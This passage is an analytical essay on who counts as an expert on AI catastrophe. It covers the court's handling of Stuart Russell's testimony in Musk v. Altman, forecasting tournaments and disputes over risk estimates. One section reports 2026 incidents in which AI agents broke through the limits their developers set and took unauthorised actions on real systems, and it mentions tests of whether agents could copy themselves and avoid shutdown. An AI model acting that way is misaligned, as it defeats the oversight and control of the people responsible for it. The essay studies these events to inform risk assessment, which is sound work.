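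The Supreme Court also said in *Kumho Tire* that experts should be as rigorous in court as experts in the relevant field are in their ordinary work. A careful astrologer could meet that standard, so judges also have to assess the field itself.

This asks a lot of judges, who are laypeople in nearly every field that comes before them. Dillon (2018) argues in *Expertise on Trial* that the existing literature would require individual judges and jurors to have expertise in every science that witnesses testify about, which is impossible. The Frye test requires less knowledge of science, since the judge only has to find out what the right scientists think. But the right scientists are harder to identify for voiceprints than for DNA statistics, and harder still for AI catastrophe.

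### Stuart Russell's evidence in Musk v. Altman

In 2026 a federal judge in California had to apply Rule 702 to testimony about AI catastrophe. Elon Musk had sued Sam Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming that OpenAI had broken its commitments as a charity by pursuing profit. Musk's lawyers proposed Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, as an expert on AI safety. Russell summarised his testimony as four opinions:

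1. AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
2. AI poses substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and systemic effects unless people invest in understanding and controlling it and make further progress.
3. Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at almost everything, despite the risks.
4. If people don't deal with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic.

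OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude Russell's testimony. Local News Matters reports that at a hearing on 13 March, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had put the risk to humanity at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, with no scientific basis. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 10 to 26 percent over the decade. The lawyer also argued that jurors might worry about themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers did not quantify the risk, and said they cited industry leaders' estimates only to support the view that it existed. Gonzalez Rogers said she would probably allow Russell's testimony but would look at the issue again.

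The judge admitted the first three of Russell's opinions and excluded the fourth in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 25 March 2026). She found him qualified to give opinions on AI's transformative power, its risks and the incentives driving it, because he had studied AI for nearly fifty years and published extensively on it, including on safety.

OpenAI objected that the third opinion rested only on Russell's word and an anonymous news article. Gonzalez Rogers pointed to his experience in AI, his work on safety policy, and the evidence he cited of massive private investment. She also relied on an earlier case where forty years in an industry was enough to support an expert's testimony. An economist might reply that a computer scientist has no special training in why companies compete. By accepting Russell's experience, Gonzalez Rogers defined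 his field more broadly than his academic discipline.

OpenAI called the fourth opinion "speculative and unreliable" and objected that Russell cited other people's probabilities of human extinction without analysing them himself. Gonzalez Rogers gave two grounds for excluding it:

- **The probabilities were not Russell's own.** Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt them as his opinion, and an expert can't act as a "conduit or transmitter" for hearsay, which means statements made outside court.
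- **They could prejudice the jury unfairly.** Rule 403 lets judges exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. She found that it did, to the extent that the opinion relied on unsupported assertions of these probabilities.

Under the first ground, experts can still use other people's work. A doctor can read a radiologist's report and then make her own diagnosis, but she can't just repeat the report to the jury as her diagnosis. The judge didn't need to decide whether Russell's method was reliable, because he hadn't adopted a probability and explained how he reached it.

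The order therefore doesn't show that AI catastrophe has no experts. Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified on AI's risks and never said that his expertise excluded the catastrophic ones. She also didn't hold that nobody could estimate the probability of extinction, or that it was low. A judge can exclude even an excellent expert's testimony as unfairly prejudicial, because that ground depends partly on how jurors might react. Her reasons also apply better to the probabilities than to the opinion itself, since a person can think that neglected risks might become catastrophic without giving a figure. She allowed the jury to hear the other three opinions without deciding whether they were true.

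Another ruling in the same order suggests that an expert may give a numerical answer to an unusual question. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. OpenAI and Microsoft objected that he had not used an accepted method. Gonzalez Rogers let him testify, partly because the circumstances were relatively novel. Wazzan had explained how he reached his estimate from factors such as Musk's share of the early funding and the stake that OpenAI's founders had proposed for Musk in 2017. Unlike the extinction probabilities, the estimate was the witness's own, and lawyers could question him about each step.

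Musk's lawyer Steven Molo tried again on 30 April, before the jury came in. He called the risks "scientifically accepted" and said many experts worldwide believed AI could kill everyone, which resembles an argument from general acceptance. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers replied, "He can testify to the risks I've found credible." She explained that the trial was not about the safety of AI or whether AI had damaged humanity, though a federal court might hold that trial one day. Musk's claims were about a charitable trust, and she didn't want the jury to get sidetracked. Her explanation was about the scope of the trial, though her remark on its own might suggest that she didn't think extinction was a credible risk.

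The jury still heard about some of the dangers. According to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), Russell testified about discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and chatbots that draw some users into psychosis. He also said that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was a threat to humanity. Musk told the jury that AI "could also kill everyone". Because he said this to explain why he had wanted to create OpenAI, the court did not have to decide whether he was an expert on extinction.

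### Witnesses who leave their field

Rules about admitting experts don't always stop them from answering questions outside their field once they are on the witness stand. Satta proposes the No Courtroom Trespassing Principle, under which expert witnesses should not make claims outside their expertise that only an expert could normally make in court.

Gerken advises experts to warn listeners when speaking outside their field. That might be enough in a television interview, but Satta thinks it fails in court because jurors may listen for hours and forget which remarks came with a warning. Jurors may also know that judges are supposed to let experts testify only within their expertise, so if the judge lets a witness continue, they have some reason to think the witness is qualified despite the warning.

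Satta illustrates the danger with Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV who spat in a guard's face in 1988. A jury convicted him of attempted murder, which in Texas required an act that could have killed the guard. Saliva doesn't transmit HIV. But the prosecution called a psychologist and an orthopaedic surgeon as experts on HIV, and both said that spitting could infect someone. A specialist who ran an HIV research programme testified for the defence that nobody had shown that it could.

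The judge could have identified the psychologist and the surgeon as trespassers from their qualifications, without knowing anything about HIV. Excluding them might not have saved Weeks, because the prosecution also called an infectious disease doctor, who testified that the chance of transmission was "low but certainly not zero". Satta thinks this doctor may have trespassed slightly, since the record didn't show that he had done research on HIV, but that the judge was right to let him testify. The defence could have questioned him about the gaps in his knowledge.

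Satta's principle is harder to apply to a hybridized question, such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction. If answering it takes expertise in every field involved, probably nobody could answer it in court. A witness who said the risk was negligible would be trespassing as much as one who said it was high. Satta allows domains to cut across disciplines, as when both botanists and agronomists are experts on the best soil for crops. A lawyer could therefore present AI catastrophe as a single domain, but the judge would still have to ask whether the witness had enough evidence and skill to answer its questions.

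Satta's treatment of the infectious-disease doctor suggests a more lenient approach. He thinks trespassing comes in degrees and judges should mainly exclude moderate and severe cases. A computer scientist who gives a probability of extinction knows more than a layperson about part of the question, so a judge might admit the estimate and let the other side show what the witness doesn't know about politics or biology. This works only if the jury can tell how much those gaps matter. In Weeks's trial, the jury convicted him even though it had heard the surgeon admit that she had no formal training in infectious diseases.

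The judge could instead ask for a separate witness on each component. Experts can already testify from an assumption, as Wazzan did when he assumed that OpenAI was liable and calculated what it would owe. A specialist in power grids could assume that an AI system had taken over a grid's control software and say how long engineers would need to restore the electricity, without having to say how likely the takeover was. The jury would then have to combine the witnesses' answers, and might multiply probabilities that weren't independent.

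Another witness could explain how the answers fit together, but would need some skill in judging and combining them, because a witness who only repeated the specialists' figures would face the same objection Russell did.

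## Whether anyone can be shown to be reliable about AI catastrophe

A judge can exclude a probability that no witness will defend, but governments still have to decide how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe, and many people offer them estimates. The table applies the conditions that emergency medicine largely met, separating the overall chance of an AI catastrophe from narrower questions, such as whether a model can complete a certain task or how well AI systems will do on a test next year.

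| Condition | Overall chance of AI catastrophe | Narrower questions about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | Only after someone fixes a definition and a date | Usually |
| Distinct task | Yes: working out how the routes and safeguards depend on one another | Often not: existing specialists already answer them |
| Repeated cases | None | Many model tests and forecasts, few serious incidents |
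| Quick, accurate feedback | None | Within hours for many tests, months or years for forecasts |
| Projectibility | Nobody has shown that success on narrower questions carries over | Partly: people who predict AI milestones well will probably do so again |

The overall question about AI catastrophe lacks the cases and feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider essential for trustworthy intuition. Success on narrower questions could make up for this if people who get those right are also more likely to be right about the overall question. Much of the dispute is about whether they are.

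### The sceptical case

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only with past cases, a theory or a record of accurate forecasts. They think none of the three works for forecasts of human extinction caused by AI.

Past cases are useful for estimating risk in car insurance, where the choice of reference class might change a driver's estimated risk by only about 20 percent. Even political events that look unique can have useful precedents. Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been the first of its kind, but people could still compare it with other failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. For AI catastrophe, people have proposed precedents such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and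 accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these precedents provide no information about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build AI far more capable than people and whether people would lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how much rarer the large ones are. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory connects small AI failures with large ones, or predicts how governments will respond to them.

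That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gave participants months to persuade one another and a financial incentive to do so. The median AI expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, put it at 0.38 percent. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter saying 12 percent or more and another quarter saying 0.25 percent or less.

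A good forecasting record may not be enough to make people believe a prediction that comes without an explanation. If someone who had predicted many elections correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a record may not reveal a tendency to exaggerate small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The two answer different sets of questions, about events ranging from nearly impossible to nearly certain. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident that the first forecaster would score better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

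These huge numbers depend on the design of the example. The two forecasters differ only on events with a chance below 1 percent, so most of the questions don't help tell them apart. A test made up only of rare events needs far fewer questions. Suppose someone gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1 percent chance, and none of them happens. If the estimates were right, the chance of this would be only about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰), so the person probably exaggerates small risks. The aliens example raises the more serious objection. The 300 events would be things like bank failures and volcanic eruptions, and someone could be very good at judging those without being any good at judging AI.

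Others have similar doubts because the estimates vary so widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who thinks predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than a more pessimistic group. These views are compatible, because someone can have a reason to prefer one poor estimate to another. But the spread by itself shows only that most of the estimates are wrong. One person could still be right, but it is hard to find out who.

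Narayanan and Kapoor direct their conclusion at governments and don't object to forecasting extinction as academic research. They believe a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so they think anyone who wants to restrict AI development has to justify their estimate of the risk. They also suspect the estimates are too high, partly because AI research and forecasting may both attract people inclined to expect drastic effects from AI. One popular scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible if it then happens, which gives uncertain forecasters a reason to choose higher probabilities.

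Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why estimates of extinction risk might be too low, because they put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. That may be a good principle for legislators, but it can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and this claim is no easier to check than the estimates are.

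They repeated the main argument in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they urged governments to reduce the uncertainty by monitoring AI failures and funding joint studies by researchers who disagree. In Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about", but said AI would have its largest effects over decades rather than months or years.

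### What the academic papers leave out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in the research on existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched two large indexes of academic journals, found 233 publications, and ended up with 81 peer-reviewed papers that met their criteria. At least two of the three reviewers read each one.

They found that many papers calculated probabilities or dates. One included a speculative estimate that AI agents built on language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05 percent. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, investment, infrastructure or political conditions that very powerful AI would need. Bareis and colleagues argue that numbers make such work seem precise, and that readers see the authors as experts because they appear able to calculate the future.

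The missing conditions are a serious gap, because an author who assumes steady progress leaves out the evidence on whether AI will reach a technical plateau. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the few exceptions in the review, argues that the difficulty of making ever smaller transistors will eventually slow AI.

The review's other criticisms weaken the case for concern less. Some papers assume without evidence that AI will become conscious, but a system could do enormous harm without being conscious. Bareis and colleagues also conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" rather than plausible outcomes that governments should prioritise, even though they think nobody can prove or disprove them. A gap in an argument leaves its conclusion unproven but doesn't make it false. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the two indexes don't cover every view in the field. Much of this debate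 takes place in blogs and books, so the review may have missed the best arguments on either side.

### What eight weeks of discussion changed

If people disagree because they haven't understood one another's arguments, their views should converge once they understand them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a test of this that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

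The institute recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the tournament. The other eleven were "concerned" participants, whom the organisers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues describe all eleven as domain experts, but the group included general researchers who knew about AI as well as specialists in AI safety. The organisers began their search with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. "Domain expert" therefore meant someone with relevant work and a good reputation, not someone who had proved reliable about AI catastrophe. Several concerned participants also had strong public records on short-run forecasts, so the two groups overlapped in skill.

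An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than a trillion dollars a year. A permanent loss of human control would not count if most people survived and the economy kept going. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
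| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100? (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Will AI kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100? | 1% | 32% |
| Will AI outperform people's thinking in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100? | 90% | 88% |
| Will AI cause extinction, halve the population or make life very bad within 1,000 years? | 30% | 40% |

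The organisers picked people who disagreed, so the gap between 0.12 and 20 percent can't show how common either view is among experts. The changes in their estimates during the project are more informative. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typo.

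Misunderstanding doesn't explain why they changed their minds so little. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, although nobody ran a blind test like Collins's. The sceptics were as confident as the concerned group that powerful AI would arrive this century, but they expected it to take much longer to displace people as the main force shaping the future. Their median date for that was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

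The groups had also started from different reference classes. The sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants pointed out that many large mammals died out after a more intelligent species reached their continent. The sceptics put less trust in arguments with many steps. Eight weeks of discussion could clarify these differences but couldn't produce past cases to show which starting point leads to better forecasts.

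Participants and organisers suggested about 250 questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. This is an average over the possible answers, so a surprising one could change some minds much more. But the participants expected nearly all of their disagreement to remain in 2030.

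### Scoring shorter forecasts

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Hickman replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that people can score forecasts of the events leading up to a catastrophe, even if they can't score forecasts of the catastrophe itself. If someone is repeatedly surprised by the speed of AI progress, others have a reason to doubt them when they say that AI is all hype. Hickman worked on the adversarial collaboration before joining Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts.

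Numbers also reveal mistakes that vague words like "very unlikely" would hide, including one in Hickman's own example. She imagines someone who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1 percent. If the attack happened, this person would raise the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because 1 percent of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate.

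Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can demonstrate skill at predicting clearly defined AI milestones, but doubt that this skill extends to predicting AI's effects on society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 published predictions about AI up to 2026. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say that his predictions about AI's social effects were generally wrong even about the direction of change, which Kokotajlo has conceded. He is only one forecaster, but his record matters because the chance of a catastrophe depends on how companies and governments react as well as on the technology.

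The sceptics' predictions can be wrong too. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their 2025 essay, argues that events had already contradicted, or would soon contradict, some of the essay's claims about how well AI systems would forecast and persuade. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor's understanding of AI deserves somewhat less trust, just as Kokotajlo's understanding of society does.

The 2022 tournament was a larger test. Its superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and its AI experts expected this in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The experts, who had also given higher estimates of extinction, came closer. But when the institute later scored all the tournament's short-run questions, it found no clear link between people's accuracy and how much long-run risk they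 expected. In 2026 it also found that experts were still underestimating AI progress.

How much this matters depends on a person's reasons for their estimate. Anyone who thought extinction unlikely because they expected AI to improve slowly now has a reason to raise their estimate. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration mostly had other reasons, since they already expected powerful AI by 2100. Faster progress might lead them to expect it sooner, but it can't show that AI systems will have dangerous goals or that people will fail to stop them.

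The lack of a link between accuracy and views on risk is also weak evidence. The scored questions covered only a few years, and many were about other subjects, such as nuclear weapons and disease. A forecaster with real insight into AI could easily have scored about the same as the others on these questions. Still, the tournament's scores do not yet give anyone a reason to prefer the high estimates or the low ones.

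Forecasts for 2100 also look much further ahead than the ones that earned superforecasters their reputation. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on forecasting by judgment covers periods of up to two years, and that the average question in one major tournament stayed open for 214 days. But Tetlock and colleagues found that on some political questions, experts forecasting 25 years ahead still did better than simple extrapolation from past rates, though much worse than they did over two years. Those questions were about slow changes in world politics that had many earlier examples.

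### Incidents as a case record

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents broke through the limits their developers had set and acted on real computer systems without authorisation. None was a catastrophe, but investigators have published accounts that could start the case record the subject lacks.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of the incidents at Level 2 on its scale for loss of control. If other investigators used the same scale, people could compare incidents across companies and years. Outsiders would also need enough access to check what the companies report. Ingram, a journalist, writes that researchers from METR spent a week at OpenAI studying one incident, which was so large that they could analyze it only with the help of other AI agents. Anyone relying on such an analysis also needs some assurance that those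 agents described the incident accurately.

The incidents are most useful for studying oversight. Investigators can find out how long the problem went unnoticed, which safeguards failed, and whether staff could stop the agents once they knew. Similar cases at several companies would show which weaknesses are common. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents it discusses never copied themselves off their developer's computers, so that incident doesn't show whether people could stop a system that had done so.

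They also provide some evidence about alignment, because they show that agents will sometimes take forbidden actions in real conditions as well as in staged tests. It is harder to establish why an agent took them. Rao warns in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* that stories can go beyond the evidence, and thinks this incident could easily mislead both the agents and the people interpreting it. An agent that breaks into a computer to complete a task does not necessarily want power, so investigators should record what it did separately from what they think it wanted.

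The reaction to an incident is evidence about politics. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the responses included questions from Congress, an industry pledge and a bill to "ban superintelligence". Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubted that small accidents would persuade rival countries to ban dangerous AI. A bill in one country falls far short of such a ban. If several more incidents lead to nothing stronger, their doubt will seem more justified.

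A list of incidents isn't enough to calculate how often they happen. Air accident investigators know roughly how many flights land safely, but outsiders rarely know how many times companies have run similar agents without trouble. Companies may also miss some incidents or not disclose them. Fewer reports could therefore mean better safeguards, less use of risky agents, or less disclosure.

Even a complete record would not show how often small failures grow into catastrophes. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. A trend based on today's systems would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but people are worried about much more capable systems. Scientists can extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones because the same physics applies to both. Nobody knows whether the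 failures of today's agents are related in a similarly regular way to those of far more capable ones.

The record could still help identify people with relevant skill. Before each year, safety researchers, sceptics and forecasters could predict how many incidents would reach each level of severity and which safeguards would fail. After several years, their scores would show who understands how AI agents fail in practice. This test would be more relevant to catastrophe than a mathematics competition, but people would still get no feedback on their judgements about the steps from a failure to a disaster.

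### Three claims to expertise

People who warn about AI catastrophe often make several kinds of claim at once. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), one essayist argues that AI could take power from humanity suddenly or gradually, that this could be more likely than not, and that an international ban on more powerful AI is the main way to prevent it. Someone could be right about how AI might cause harm but wrong about the odds, or know which precautions work without knowing how likely a disaster is.

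Claims about how AI could cause harm have the best evidence. Safety researchers warned that AI systems might get around the limits placed on them, and agents have since done so in real incidents. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that has treated loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, says that real events now support arguments that were once theoretical. Testers can also reproduce some kinds of failure, so they don't have to rely on a few memorable cases.

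The strongest evidence against claims of reliability about AI catastrophe is the list of harms that people got wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many people expected AI to manipulate elections soon, which they say has not happened, while most observers failed to foresee that chatbots would contribute to psychosis in some users. Anyone who names enough dangers will eventually be right about one, so a fair assessment has to count the errors too. A system that breaks into a computer has completed only the early steps of a route to catastrophe. Nobody has observed the later steps, which depend on material and political conditions that Bareis and colleagues found most papers leave out.

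Claims about which measures reduce the danger don't always require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. An engineer can show that seat belts save lives without knowing the chance that a particular driver will crash. Researchers can likewise run the same AI agent with and without a safeguard and count how often it does something forbidden. Investigators can then study incidents to find out whether the safeguard works outside the laboratory.

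Well-informed people disagree about whether some of the most important measures would help or do harm. The January 2026 essay considers a ban on more powerful AI essential. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting who can have powerful AI could make catastrophe more likely, because many services would depend on the same few models and fewer outside researchers could study them. In May 2026 they argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* for resilience instead, meaning preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply defending Kokotajlo's side, denies that controlling AI systems would be enough if their goals were wrong. Tests on today's models can't settle these disputes, which concern stronger systems and how governments would use their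 powers. Experts are easier to trust on measures that make sense under either view, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of incidents.

Claims about the overall probability have the weakest support. The best evidence for them is indirect. Some people forecast other events very well, and experts have shown some skill over 25 years. But nobody has shown that such skill carries over to AI catastrophes, and the two groups in the adversarial collaboration finished with medians more than 160 times apart. Some participants didn't trust their own figures, and one called theirs a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate".

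One person's probability can still be better founded than another's if its parts are consistent, it takes account of evidence on every component, and it doesn't depend on a prediction that has already failed. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard in mathematics in 2025. Someone who had assumed this would not happen until 2035, and never revised their estimate, is worse placed than someone who made the same assumption but revised theirs. But these reasons show only comparative expertise, because even the better estimate may be too inaccurate to rely on.
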